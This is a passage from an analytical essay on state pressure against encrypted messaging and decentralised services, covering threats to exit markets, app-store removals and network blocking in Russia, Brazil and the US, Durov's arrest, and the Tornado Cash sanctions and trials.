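Both sides could claim success, but the episode does not show that the threats worked. Security researchers had raised the same objections, as had Apple, which sold far more in Britain than Signal did. Even without the threats, a minister might have had to admit that the technology did not exist. The outcome also does not show that the companies were bluffing, because they had promised to leave if they were forced to weaken encryption, and they received no such order that year.

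The same summer, Apple opposed plans to tighten the rules on technical capability notices and said it might withdraw FaceTime and iMessage from Britain. Parliament passed the changes in 2024. Apple then received a notice and removed one storage setting, but kept FaceTime and iMessage. A government might have concluded that it should take Apple's largest threats less seriously, though the notice may not have covered those two services.

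### Signal in Sweden and WhatsApp in India

In February 2025 Whittaker told the Swedish broadcaster SVT that Signal would leave Sweden if a planned law made it store users' messages for the police. The Swedish armed forces, which had told their staff to use Signal for unclassified calls, warned that meeting the demand would create weaknesses that others could exploit.

Signal's threats to leave are credible because it is a donation-funded non-profit, and storing messages would defeat its purpose. Sweden is also a small market for it. But Signal made its threat there before the government had put a bill to parliament, so it risked nothing, and neither side had to show that it would follow through. If ministers do soften such a plan, an objection from their own army may well have mattered more than the prospect of losing an app.

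India is a harder market to leave. Rules issued in 2021 require large messaging services to be able to identify the first sender of a message if a court or the government orders it. WhatsApp sued because tracing one message would require it to keep track of everyone's. In April 2024 its lawyer told the Delhi High Court that if the company had to break encryption, "WhatsApp goes".

India had about 500 million of WhatsApp's roughly two billion users at the time. Leaving would therefore have lost WhatsApp more users than complying, unless complying drove away more than a third of its users elsewhere. The calculation is crude, since WhatsApp earns less from an average Indian user than from an American one, but the threat to leave India was clearly much weaker than the one in Britain. The Indian government did not appear alarmed. In July 2024 the responsible minister told parliament that neither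 WhatsApp nor Meta had informed the government of any plan to close.

In the three years between the rules and that hearing, WhatsApp neither left nor agreed to trace messages. The slow lawsuit suited both sides, since WhatsApp did not have to decide whether to leave and the government did not have to find out. A threat to leave may therefore seem to be working only because a court has not yet ruled.

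In 2022 the Indian government ordered providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a customer's internet address by sending traffic through the provider's servers, to record who their customers were and keep the records for five years. ExpressVPN, NordVPN and Surfshark removed their servers from India but continued selling to Indians through servers elsewhere, and India kept the rule. A VPN company can move its servers out of a country at little expense, so its threat to leave is credible, but a government that loses only a few rented servers has little reason to give way.

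### Proton in Switzerland

Proton, a Swiss company that sells encrypted email, faces a different problem because the pressure comes from its own government. In 2025 the Swiss government proposed extending its surveillance rules to require more online services to identify their customers and keep records about them. Proton's chief executive said the company would leave Switzerland if the rules took effect.

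A foreign company can refuse an order and wait to see what happens. But Proton's managers and offices are within reach of Swiss courts, so refusing is dangerous. If Proton left Switzerland, it would have to move its managers and offices and would lose a selling point, since it has long advertised Swiss privacy law to customers.

In July 2025, before any decision on the proposed Swiss surveillance rules, Proton announced that it was moving most of its physical infrastructure out of Switzerland because of the uncertainty, starting with the servers for a new AI assistant. It named Germany and Norway as places where it was building. Because moving servers costs money, the move is stronger evidence of Proton's willingness to leave than a statement would be. Surveillance law may not have been the only reason, since European customers were also looking for services hosted in the EU. The move also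 offers limited protection, because German courts have jurisdiction over servers in Germany and Proton must still answer to Swiss courts while its head office is in Switzerland.

### Canada in 2026

Canada's Bill C-22, a surveillance bill that the Senate is now considering, has drawn more threats than any of these. By June 2026, Signal and the search company DuckDuckGo were considering leaving, and VPN providers were threatening to leave or cut back their services, according to Global News' *Signal, DuckDuckGo among firms weighing Canada exit over lawful access bill*. In November, Geist (2026) wrote in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 282* that the number of such companies was still growing.

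Signal's vice president for strategy, Udbhav Tiwari, told Canadian senators and other lawmakers about its objections in October. Riehl (2026) reports in *Signal VP reminds lawmakers the secure messaging app won't comply* that Tiwari fears the government could order Signal to share encryption keys, to collect far more metadata and store it for six months, or to change the app so that it gathers more about its users. He said Signal would not make such changes for one country because they would put people everywhere at risk. This is the argument from *f*, the damage abroad, and it is convincing in Signal's case.

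The early threats did not stop the House of Commons from passing the bill before its summer break. The threats may have influenced amendments or the Senate's willingness to hold hearings, but Canadian civil liberties groups were also demanding changes, and nobody can separate the effects. The companies still operate in Canada, but this does not show that they were bluffing, because the law they object to is not yet in force.

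In August 2023 Meta carried out a threat to remove news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, after Parliament passed a law that would have made it pay publishers. Ministers did not repeal the law, and they made a deal with Google worth C$100 million a year. Meta had said that news was a very small part of what people saw in their feeds, which explains why it was willing to remove it. The dispute was about money, not surveillance, but it suggests that a Canadian government can tolerate the loss of a feature. It leaves open whether losing Signal would hurt more.

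Canadian firms have fewer choices. Tailscale, which makes software for private networks, and the VPN company Windscribe are both based in Toronto and signed a letter asking ministers for further amendments. Like Proton, they could escape Canadian orders only by moving their businesses and staff abroad.

Even Signal would not leave Canada by switching off its service. Tiwari said that Signal has never deliberately cut off a country. It refuses to comply, and states such as Russia and China order internet providers to interfere with its connections. Canadians would lose the app only if their government did the same. Tiwari accepted that the result could be a stalemate but thought it very unlikely, given the powers in the bill. The government would be visibly responsible for the block and would take the blame, and users' access would depend on whether Canadian network operators carried out the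 order.

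## Pressure on app stores, networks and company staff

Even if Signal refuses every order, Canada could have network operators block it, because encryption hides a message's contents but cannot ensure its delivery. A state that cannot compel the provider can also turn to the other intermediaries that a messaging service depends on.

States apply this pressure for two purposes. Sometimes they want to read private messages or identify the senders, which encryption can prevent. At other times they want to block public access to an app, an account or a post. Encryption is almost irrelevant there, because a store can remove an app without decrypting anything.

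### What each intermediary can stop

| Point of control | Who holds it | What pressure can achieve | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store listing | Apple and Google in most countries | Ends new downloads and updates | Copies already on phones, which normally keep working |
| Push notifications | Apple and Google | Silences alerts while the app is closed; reveals which account received an alert, and when | Messages that the app fetches when the user opens it |
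| Hosting | Cloud and data centre firms | Takes servers offline until the provider finds others | Messages that only users' devices can decrypt |
| Domain name | Registrars, registries and national name systems | Stops browsers from finding the service by name | Apps that already hold the servers' numerical addresses |
| Network filtering | Network operators, often with state equipment | Blocks or slows traffic inside one country | Users abroad, and users who disguise their traffic |
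| Payments | Card networks, banks and app stores | Cuts off income | Free services with donors or reserves elsewhere |

Some of these intermediaries are much easier to replace than others. WikiLeaks found new servers within days of losing Amazon's hosting in December 2010. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling its donations the same month, and WikiLeaks found no good substitute. It said the payment blockade had cost it 95% of its revenue, and suspended publishing in October 2011.

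### Russia's failed block of Telegram, 2018 to 2020

Russia's campaign against Telegram began as a dispute over private messages. In July 2017 the FSB, the domestic security service, demanded the means to decrypt messages from six phone numbers it linked to terrorism. Telegram refused, saying it held no keys to its optional "secret chats", which are end-to-end encrypted. That claim did not cover ordinary Telegram chats, which the company stores on its servers in a form it can decrypt. On 13 April 2018 a Moscow court ordered a nationwide block of Telegram.

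Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, told operators to discard traffic to Telegram's IP addresses. Telegram rented new addresses from Amazon and Google and sent them to users' phones in push notifications. The regulator then blocked cloud addresses in whole ranges, with more than 15 million addresses blocked at the peak. This disrupted online shops and ticket sales for the Kremlin's museums, but Telegram kept working for most people.

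Roskomnadzor also asked Apple and Google to remove Telegram from their Russian stores. Apple kept the listing, but Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, said Apple had approved no Telegram updates anywhere in the world from mid-April until the start of June. That spring, Google and Amazon ended domain fronting, which hides a connection's real destination behind an unrelated site on the same cloud. Neither company attributed the change to Russia. Signal had used domain fronting to get past censors in Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and lost it after Amazon threatened to close Signal's account.

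The regulator lifted the block on 18 June 2020, citing Durov's stated willingness to help fight terrorism and extremism. By then, Telegram had 30 million users in Russia, according to Durov, and government bodies were using it to publish coronavirus news.

Telegram stayed available with little help from encryption. It could change addresses faster than officials could list them, and the new addresses belonged to companies that Russian businesses needed. To stop Telegram, Russia would have had to break much of its own commercial internet, which it was not ready to do in 2018.

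### What Russia had achieved by late 2026

Over the following years, Russia worked to block services with less disruption to others. A law in force since November 2019 requires operators to install filtering equipment that Roskomnadzor controls centrally. The equipment can recognise a service by the pattern of its traffic, so the regulator no longer has to block the whole cloud that hosts it. An early attempt to slow Twitter, in March 2021, also slowed microsoft.com because the filter caught every domain containing "t.co", Twitter's short address.

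Russia's regulator blocked Signal in August 2024 and disabled voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram a year later. In February 2026 it began slowing Telegram and removed WhatsApp's domain from the national domain name system. The state promoted a replacement, Max, made by the Russian company VK. Since September 2025, phones sold in Russia have had to come with Max installed. Max stays available when the authorities limit mobile internet to approved services. It has no end-to-end encryption, so the authorities can get its messages from VK.

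The effect on WhatsApp is large but incomplete. According to CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026), the analytics firm Digital Budget estimates that WhatsApp's monthly users on Android phones in Russia fell from 82 million in September 2025 to 57.9 million a year later. The number fell fastest in January (13%) and February (10%), rose in July and August, then slipped by 0.5% in September. Telegram grew from 91 million to 114 million over the same year.

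These figures overstate how much people still use both apps. Digital Budget counts anyone who opened the app and did something in it at least once in a month, even if no message got through. SecurityLab's *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* (2026), an article about Russians spending less time online, gives far larger falls. Both sets of figures could be right if many people kept the apps but opened them less often.

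Even a block that most people get around can disrupt many conversations, because a conversation needs at least two people. WhatsApp kept about 71% of its users. If the rest had left at random, both people would remain in only about half of two-person chats (0.71² ≈ 0.50), and all members would remain in only about 3% of ten-person groups. Friends tend to leave together, so the damage is probably smaller, but a state can still gain a good deal from such a block.

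### Threats to company staff

Russia wanted one app gone before its parliamentary election in September 2021. The app, from the team of the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny, told voters which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party. The authorities could call it illegal because a court had already declared Navalny's organisations extremist. Apple and Google at first left it up.

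According to the *Washington Post*, FSB agents went to the home of Google's most senior executive in Moscow and gave her 24 hours to have the app removed or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under another name, but the agents found her there. The *New York Times* reported that officials had named individual employees who would face prosecution. Google and Apple both removed the app on 17 September, the first day of voting.

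The removal required no judge or technical skill. Its timing mattered more than its duration, since an election app is of little use after the polls close. Another law passed that July required foreign internet companies with more than 500,000 daily users in Russia to open an office there, which would have given the state more people to threaten.

A threat to staff has less effect if the company cannot do what the state wants, though staff may still be arrested. In March 2016 Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, a Facebook vice-president, because WhatsApp had not supplied messages in a drug case. WhatsApp said that it did not have them. An appeal judge released Dzodan the next day, and the police did not get the messages. The FSB knew that Google, by contrast, could remove the Navalny app in minutes.

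### Removals from Apple's Chinese store

In China the state rarely needs to threaten anyone, because Apple removes apps that regulators say break local law. Apple told two US senators that it had removed 674 VPN apps from its Chinese store in 2017, after the government required VPN services to have a licence. In April 2024 it removed WhatsApp, Signal, Telegram and Threads. Chinese network filters already blocked all four, so the removals mainly affected people who had been using them through a VPN.

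The threat-to-leave model explains much of Apple's compliance. Greater China, which includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, brought in about 17% of Apple's sales in its 2024 financial year. At that share, leaving would pay only if compliance drove away more than a fifth of Apple's business elsewhere, and no app removal has come near that. This calculation also leaves out Apple's reliance on the Chinese factories that assemble most iPhones.

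Apple's App Store transparency report for 2022 counts the apps it removed because a government demanded it:

| Country | Apps removed in 2022 |
|---|---|
| China (mainland) | 1,435 |
| India | 14 |
| Pakistan | 10 |
| Russia | 7 |
| All others | 8 |
| Total | 1,474 |

China accounted for 97% of the 2022 total. The total does not measure political censorship, though, because it counts games removed for lacking a Chinese licence the same as VPNs. It is also out of date for Russia, where Apple removed 25 VPN apps from its store at Roskomnadzor's request in July 2024, more than three times the Russian figure for all of 2022.

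### X in Brazil, 2024

Brazil's dispute with X, formerly Twitter, was about public posts. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court ordered X to block accounts he held responsible for disinformation and attacks on democracy. X called the orders censorship. On 17 August 2024 it closed its Brazilian office, saying Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative.

Closing the office protected X's staff but left the service open to suspension, because Brazilian law requires companies operating there to have a local representative. On 30 August Moraes suspended X nationwide until it named one. He set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day for anyone who used a VPN to reach it. He also ordered Apple and Google to remove X and several VPN apps, but withdrew that part within hours. The satellite operator Starlink, controlled by X's owner, Elon Musk, at first refused to block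 the site but later complied.

X came back briefly in September when it moved its traffic to Cloudflare, where it shared addresses with many other sites. Telegram had used a similar method in 2018, but Cloudflare cooperated with the Brazilian regulator to separate X's traffic. X then blocked the accounts, appointed a representative and paid its fines, and Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October. The suspension worked in under six weeks because X wanted its more than 20 million Brazilian users back and could do everything the judge asked.

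Iraq seems to be trying something similar. It blocked Telegram in November 2026 and gave the company 30 days to correct what the authorities called violations, according to Москва 24's *Мессенджер Telegram заблокировали в Ираке* (2026).

### ICEBlock and Eyes Up in the United States

The American disputes of 2025 also concerned publication. They are a useful test because the developer of one app had protected its users' privacy unusually well. ICEBlock let people report sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents and alerted users within five miles. According to EFF's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for the developer, Joshua Aaron, the app had no accounts and kept no internet addresses or activity logs. Like Signal, Aaron would have had almost no user data to hand over in response to a subpoena.

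Apple approved the app in April 2025 after about five weeks of review that involved its lawyers. The app had around 20,000 users until CNN covered it on 30 June, and more than a million by October. Senior officials said publicly that Aaron might face prosecution. On 2 October Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that her department had demanded that Apple remove the app, and Apple did so that day. Existing copies stayed on phones, but new users could not download the app. Aaron also abandoned an Android version because Google was removing similar apps.

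Officials argued that such apps endangered agents, and linked the apps to a shooting at an ICE facility in Dallas that September. In his complaint, Aaron says the officials offered no evidence for the link, and compares ICEBlock to the speed-trap alerts in Apple's own Maps app.

Aaron sued in December 2025. The government replied that he had no standing to sue, because he had merely assumed that official criticism caused the removal and had not ruled out that Apple acted for its own reasons. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi* records no decision on that argument by mid-November 2026. Apple has since made his case harder by telling a member of Congress in September that it had removed the app for safety reasons, according to AppleInsider's *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker* (2026).

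A parallel case, which moved faster, involved Eyes Up, an app by Mark Hodges that archives moderator-checked videos of ICE operations and does not show where agents are now. Apple removed it in October 2025, a month after approving it, under a rule against "mean-spirited" content, according to *Rosado et al. v. Bondi et al.* by the free speech organisation FIRE. Facebook then disabled a Chicago group of nearly 100,000 members that shared ICE sightings. FIRE sued on behalf of Hodges and the group's founder, Kassandra Rosado, in February 2026.

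In April Judge Jorge Alonso found that the government's "thinly veiled threats" had probably violated the First Amendment. His *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) barred officials from any action, "formal or informal", to make Facebook suppress the group. Focal News' *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026) reports that the government settled in November, accepted a permanent injunction and must notify Apple and Meta of the ruling.

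This case is the clearest support so far for premise 4, that law can make coercion harder, but the legal remedy is limited. Goldman (2026), in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives*, points out that the judge cannot order Apple or Facebook to restore the tools, because a private company may choose what it carries. In his view, the government had already won by keeping both tools offline for months. An injunction binds the officials who made the threat, but a company may still keep the tools offline because it remembers the threat.

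### The arrest of Telegram's founder in France

French police arrested Durov at an airport near Paris on 24 August 2024. Four days later judges placed him under formal investigation, set bail at €5 million and barred him from leaving the country, a condition they later relaxed. The allegations fall into three groups:

- complicity in crimes that people committed through Telegram, including drug dealing, fraud and the distribution of child abuse images;
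- refusing to give investigators information that the law entitled them to;
- supplying encryption services in France without the declaration that French law requires.

The first group concerns illegal content, much of it in public channels, and stronger or weaker encryption would have made no difference to it. The second concerns access to data, mostly data that Telegram had. The third, which concerns paperwork, is the only one that involves encryption itself.

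A month after the arrest, Telegram announced that it would give authorities with valid legal requests the internet addresses and phone numbers of people who broke its rules. Its earlier policy had mentioned only terrorism suspects. Telegram reported that in the United States it met 14 requests, affecting 108 users, in the first nine months of 2024, and 900 requests, affecting 2,253 users, in the full year. In France it met 4, 6, 210 and 673 requests in the four quarters of 2024.

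Durov said that little had changed. He said Telegram had been able to disclose such data in most countries since 2018, and that European requests rose because the police had begun using the correct channel. The figures he gave for India (2,461, 2,151 and 2,380 in the first three quarters) and Brazil (75, 63 and 65) partly support him, since Telegram evidently cooperated with some governments before his arrest. But use of the correct channel hardly explains the jump from 14 to 886 in the United States, where the European rules he cited do not apply. The arrest and the new policy are more likely causes, though the police may also have sent more requests once they expected answers.

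Telegram has long said that it stores ordinary chats under keys split between legal entities in several countries, so that no single court can compel it to hand them over. This resembles the shared keys in Larkpost's third design. But if one man can instruct all the key holders, a state can get around the split by coercing only him. Nothing public suggests that Telegram has given France the content of any chat.

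The case is still open more than two years later. Investigators questioned Durov for a fourth time in July 2026, according to Ведомости's *Дурова в четвертый раз допросили в Париже по делу 2024 года* (2026). The session lasted over six hours, and his lawyers said they had still seen no evidence for the accusations (AFP report in Москва 24's *Допрос Павла Дурова во Франции по делу Telegram длился более 6 часов*, 2026). On 31 July his lawyer told the state news agency that he had nothing to say about the continuing investigation (РИА Новости's *Адвокат Дурова ответил на вопрос о расследовании дела во Франции*, 2026). In Russia, the FSB has issued an international warrant for Durov for alleged complicity in terrorism, according to a *Le Figaro* article in ИноСМИ's *Дурова загнали в ловушку* (2026).

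### How many people use the workarounds

Engineers often respond to these cases by saying that users can install the app directly, open it in a browser or use a VPN. All three work, but the evidence suggests that the number of people each one works for varies widely.

Android users can install an app directly by downloading its file from a website. Apple allows alternatives to its store only in a few places, chiefly the European Union and Japan, so an American who wanted ICEBlock on a new iPhone after October 2025 had no practical way to get it. Even on Android, the warnings about direct installation put people off. Epic Games distributed its hugely popular game *Fortnite* outside Google's store for 18 months but gave up in April 2020, complaining that Google put such software at a disadvantage. A small messaging app is unlikely to have more success with direct installation.

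A web app doesn't need an app store's permission. Eyes Up is still available on its own website, as well as on Google Play. But a website depends on the companies that provide its hosting and domain name, and a state can pressure them too. Tampering with an encrypted messenger is also harder to detect when it runs as a web app, because the browser fetches the program again on each visit. Larkpost could serve Ana an altered copy once and a clean one the next day, and the public release logs for phone apps would not record it.

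Circumvention tools have by far the largest proven use. In a spring 2025 poll by the independent Levada Centre, a little over a third of Russians said they used a VPN. Telegram did even better from 2018 to 2020 because it built evasion into the app, so most users had to do nothing. That advantage lasts only while the app can receive updates, which a state that controls the app store can stop.

Some people move to another service instead of giving in or evading the block. CNews' *Все не заблокируют. Россияне стремительно перебираются в экзотические мессенджеры* (2026) reported that Russian interest in little-known messengers rose by a quarter in three months. The apps it names include BiP, imo, KakaoTalk and WeChat. WeChat has no end-to-end encryption, so a Russian who leaves WhatsApp for it relies on a provider that holds the keys, as in Larkpost's first design.

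## Decentralised control and the people behind it

When Russia, Brazil or France wanted something from an internet company, officials could find an executive, an office or a founder to pressure. Designers of decentralised systems try to ensure that nobody can be pressured in this way. But the powers to read, change and stop a system are separate, and different people may hold them.

### Who can read, change and stop a system

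Anyone can read every payment on Bitcoin's public ledger, but no single firm can alter it. Signal cannot read its users' messages, but it can change the app or shut the service down. On Mastodon, a social network of thousands of independently run servers, an administrator can read private messages on her own server because Mastodon does not encrypt them end to end. She can also shut that server down, but the others will keep running.

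When several people share the power to approve releases, as Larkpost's five key holders do, requiring more signatures makes a release harder to force but easier to block. If *k* of *n* holders must sign and a state can coerce *r* of them, it can force a release when *r* ≥ *k* and block one when *r* > *n* − *k*. With seven holders, five required signatures and three holders the state can coerce, it cannot force a release, but it can block every release, including security fixes, because only four holders remain free to sign.

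| Signatures required, out of seven | Holders a state needs to force a release | Holders it needs to block one | What a state with three holders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | Force a release |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | Block releases |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | Block releases |

A bare majority is the only threshold in the table at which three coerced holders can neither approve spyware nor cause a delay. A group that fears spyware much more than delay might still choose a threshold of five.

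As with Telegram's split keys, the rule works only if each holder can refuse independently. Access to users' data may also depend on different people from those who sign updates, since the signers need not hold any key to that data.

### Skype's move to central servers

Skype launched in 2003 as a network that connected users directly. It relied on some users' computers, called supernodes, to help the others find each other. But Skype's owner wrote the program, kept its code secret and ran the login servers, so the owner could redesign the network with an update.

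In December 2010 a software fault crashed many of the supernodes and took Skype offline for about a day. Microsoft bought the company in 2011 and in 2012 replaced the users' supernodes with thousands of its own servers. Microsoft said the change made the service more reliable and that Skype had planned it before the sale.

No public document supports the speculation, mentioned by Kamp, that the NSA was behind Skype's sale to Microsoft. The Snowden documents weaken the theory. According to the *Guardian*, they dated the start of the NSA's collection of Skype data to February 2011, before Microsoft owned the company, so the agency did not need a new owner to get access. The newspaper also reported that the collection of Skype video calls had tripled by mid-2012, which leaves open whether the redesign helped.

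The original design spread out the work of connecting calls, but one owner kept the power to change the software and needed only an ordinary commercial reason to use it.

### How Tornado Cash worked

The developers of Tornado Cash tried to give up the power that Skype's owners had kept. Their program runs on Ethereum, a blockchain, or public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. Ethereum also runs small programs called smart contracts. Anyone who learns which address on the ledger is yours can trace your payments. In his opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Willett (2024) describes a man who used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him.

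Tornado Cash broke the link between the payer and the recipient, as Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, explain:

1. The user's device creates a random secret and calculates a commitment from it, a fingerprint that does not reveal the secret.
2. She pays a fixed amount, such as 1 ETH (a unit of Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool. The pool's smart contract adds her commitment to its list.
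3. Later she sends the contract a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she knows the secret behind one of the commitments without showing which.
4. The contract checks the proof and pays 1 ETH to a new address of her choice.

The fixed amounts keep observers from matching a deposit to a withdrawal by size. Ethereum charges a fee for each transaction, and a new address has no money to pay it. If a user sent money there from her old address, she would expose the link between the two. A third party called a relayer could therefore submit the withdrawal for her and keep a small fee.

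The privacy depended on the number of depositors. If 1,000 people have each deposited 1 ETH and not yet withdrawn it, an observer who sees a withdrawal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing whose it is. A lone depositor has no privacy, although the cryptography works just as well for her.

At first the developers could change the pools. In 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, after which nobody could change or remove at least 20 of the contracts. Holders of the TORN token could still vote on optional features, including the register of relayers. In May 2023 an attacker seized control of the voting and the token's price fell by 40%, but no vote could change the pools.

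### The sanctions of 2022

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) added the Tornado Cash website and 37 of its contracts to the American sanctions list, which prohibits Americans from dealing with them. The Treasury alleged that the service had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019. Its users included the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group that had stolen over $600 million from a single cryptocurrency project earlier in 2022.

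The pools kept working because nobody could switch them off. But the main websites went offline, some cryptocurrency exchanges refused transactions connected with the pools, and the code-hosting company GitHub removed the project's pages. Users could still send instructions straight to the contracts, but that took more skill than using a website.

Use of Tornado Cash fell sharply after the sanctions. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) counted its transactions on Ethereum until December 2023 in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 before the sanctions to 307 afterwards, and withdrawals fell from 1,093 to 341. Cristodaro and colleagues also included two other blockchains on which Tornado Cash ran, and found that activity on all three fell by more than 90% within a month.

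Two studies disagree about how much money stayed in Tornado Cash's pools after the sanctions. Brownworth and colleagues found more in every Ethereum pool except the largest, which takes deposits of 100 ETH. Cristodaro and colleagues found that the Ethereum pools together lost over two thirds of their value within 18 months. Much of the gap probably arises because Brownworth and colleagues compared averages, and their average for the earlier period includes the first months of 2020, when the pools were small. The 100 ETH pool also held most of the money, so its losses could outweigh growth in the others. People moving small sums may therefore still have had enough other users to hide among, while people moving large sums did not.

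The sanctions probably drove away honest users before criminals. Willett observed that they did not stop the North Koreans from withdrawing their money, since the pools pay anyone with a valid proof. An American donor had much more to fear from the Treasury than a North Korean hacker did. Honest users who stayed then had fewer people to hide among, and a larger share of those people were probably criminals.

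### The appeals ruling on unchangeable code

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury, and on 26 November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for them. The sanctions law lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Judge Willett, who wrote the opinion, held that property must be something a person can own, and that owning something means at least being able to exclude others from it. Because nobody can exclude anyone from the Tornado Cash pools, he concluded that they are not property and the Treasury could not block them.

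The Treasury replied that its regulations define property to include contracts and services. Willett answered that a smart contract is only software, not a legal contract, and that even the regulations list only things that people can own. The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools. Willett found that any fees came from the register of relayers, which token holders could still change, and that the developers earned nothing from the pools.

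The users won because the developers had given up control in 2020. Contracts that somebody could still alter remained open to sanctions, and the court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organisation the Treasury could sanction. The ruling also rests on the wording of a 1970s law, which Willett suggested Congress might update.

The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025 and argued that this left the court nothing to decide. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* recounts that the users objected within days and pressed for a final judgment. In April a Texas judge granted one, declaring the sanctions unlawful and barring the Treasury from imposing them again.

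The sanctions had lasted 31 months when they were removed. Cristodaro and colleagues followed the pools until June 2025 and saw no revival. The law did limit the state here, as we would expect from premise 4 of the argument, but no court could order users to return to the pools.

### The prosecution of the developers

The ruling protected the code but not the people who wrote it. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of the three main developers, two days after the sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months. He argued that nobody could control what users did with the pools, but the judges held that he and his colleagues had chosen to build the system without any means of preventing abuse. Pertsev appealed, and the court released him under electronic monitoring in February 2025.

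American prosecutors charged the other two Tornado Cash founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, on 23 August 2023. Semenov, a Russian, remained outside US custody. Storm, who lived in the United States, stood trial in New York in the summer of 2025. Prosecutors concentrated on the parts of the service that people still ran, such as the website and the relayer system, and on what Storm knew about the stolen money. In August the jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and to break sanctions.

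Two weeks later a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, said that writing code without ill intent was not a crime, and that the department would not bring new unlicensed-transmission charges over truly decentralised software that never takes custody of users' money. Storm asked the judge to overturn his conviction. In March 2026 prosecutors nevertheless asked to retry him on the two undecided charges.

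Legislators have tried to give developers firmer protection than a speech provides. In July 2025 the House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act, a broad cryptocurrency bill that includes a version of the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act. Under that version, a developer who has no power to move users' money would not count as a money transmitter. Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden introduced a separate version in January 2026. Such a rule would directly address the charge Storm was convicted of, but it would not necessarily protect a developer from the other two, which depend on what the developer knew and intended.

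Pertsev and Storm both claimed to be unable to do what was asked of them, as Signal does when it answers a subpoena, but the claim worked much worse for them. Signal could show that it had no records to give, while the developers had to explain why they had built something they could not control and why they kept running a website for it after learning that thieves used it.

### How Ethereum's builders left out sanctioned payments

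Even a contract that nobody can alter needs somebody to process its transactions, and in practice whoever assembles the next block decides which transactions it includes. This complicates the promise, described in a 2015 essay on The Society Pages, that the authorities cannot shut Ethereum down because nobody controls it.

Every 12 seconds, Ethereum randomly picks a participant, called the proposer, to add a block. Proposers could assemble blocks themselves, but specialist firms called builders can earn more from the same transactions by how they choose and order them. A builder sends its block to a relay, an intermediary that tells the proposer who built the block and how much it pays. The proposer signs the block without seeing its contents. Spiesberger, Beyer and Hartenstein (2026), in *Why Ethereum Needs Fairness Mechanisms that Do Not Depend on Participants' Altruism*, report that about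 91% of blocks come from centralised building services.

One of the two main ways researchers have measured the effect of the sanctions is to count blocks that came through relays with a policy of refusing sanctioned transactions. The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* reports counts from the monitoring site MEV Watch. The share was 80% in November 2022 and fell to 27% after many validators (the participants from whom Ethereum draws its proposers) switched to other relays. This method measures policy, so it counts a block even if no sanctioned transaction was waiting. However, Heimbach, Kiffer and colleagues (2023), in *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation*, found that every relay promising to comply with the sanctions had let some sanctioned transactions through.

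The other method is to examine the blocks themselves. Brownworth and colleagues identified who built each block and whether it contained a Tornado Cash transaction. Only around 1% of blocks did, and that share rose over the first year, which suggests that the refusals were not keeping the transactions out. But the share is an imperfect measure of refusal because it also rises when more people use Tornado Cash. The pattern for individual builders is clearer. Towards the end of August 2023, builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped including these transactions. From then until December, one firm, Titan Builder, included nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that appeared in the major builders' blocks.

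Brownworth and colleagues attribute the change to a court decision of 17 August 2023 that upheld the sanctions and was later reversed on appeal. But prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov six days after that decision. Either event could have alarmed a builder's lawyers, and the data cannot separate their effects.

Refusal by most builders delays a payment without preventing it. If a share *q* of blocks would accept the transaction, and each block is an independent draw, the average wait is 12/*q* seconds:

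| Blocks whose makers refuse | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 12 seconds |
| 80% | 1 minute |
| 89% | Just under 2 minutes |
| 99% | 20 minutes |
| All | For ever |

*Censorship Resistance and Compliance Behavior in the Ethereum Consensus Mechanism* found that partial enforcement did not remove sanctioned transactions from the network. This fits the threshold rule with *k* = 1, because one willing builder is enough to include a transaction, so a state has to stop them all. By late 2023, a state would have had to stop little more than one firm.

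Ethereum's rules were neutral throughout, but they let whoever makes a block leave out any transaction, and large builders had American legal risks to consider. Blocks with Tornado Cash transactions also paid proposers 15% to 23% less, so those who accepted them gave up income. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025) concludes that the system's censorship resistance came from large participants who valued it for its own sake. But the two largest proposers made about 40% of blocks, so that resistance could weaken if they changed their minds.

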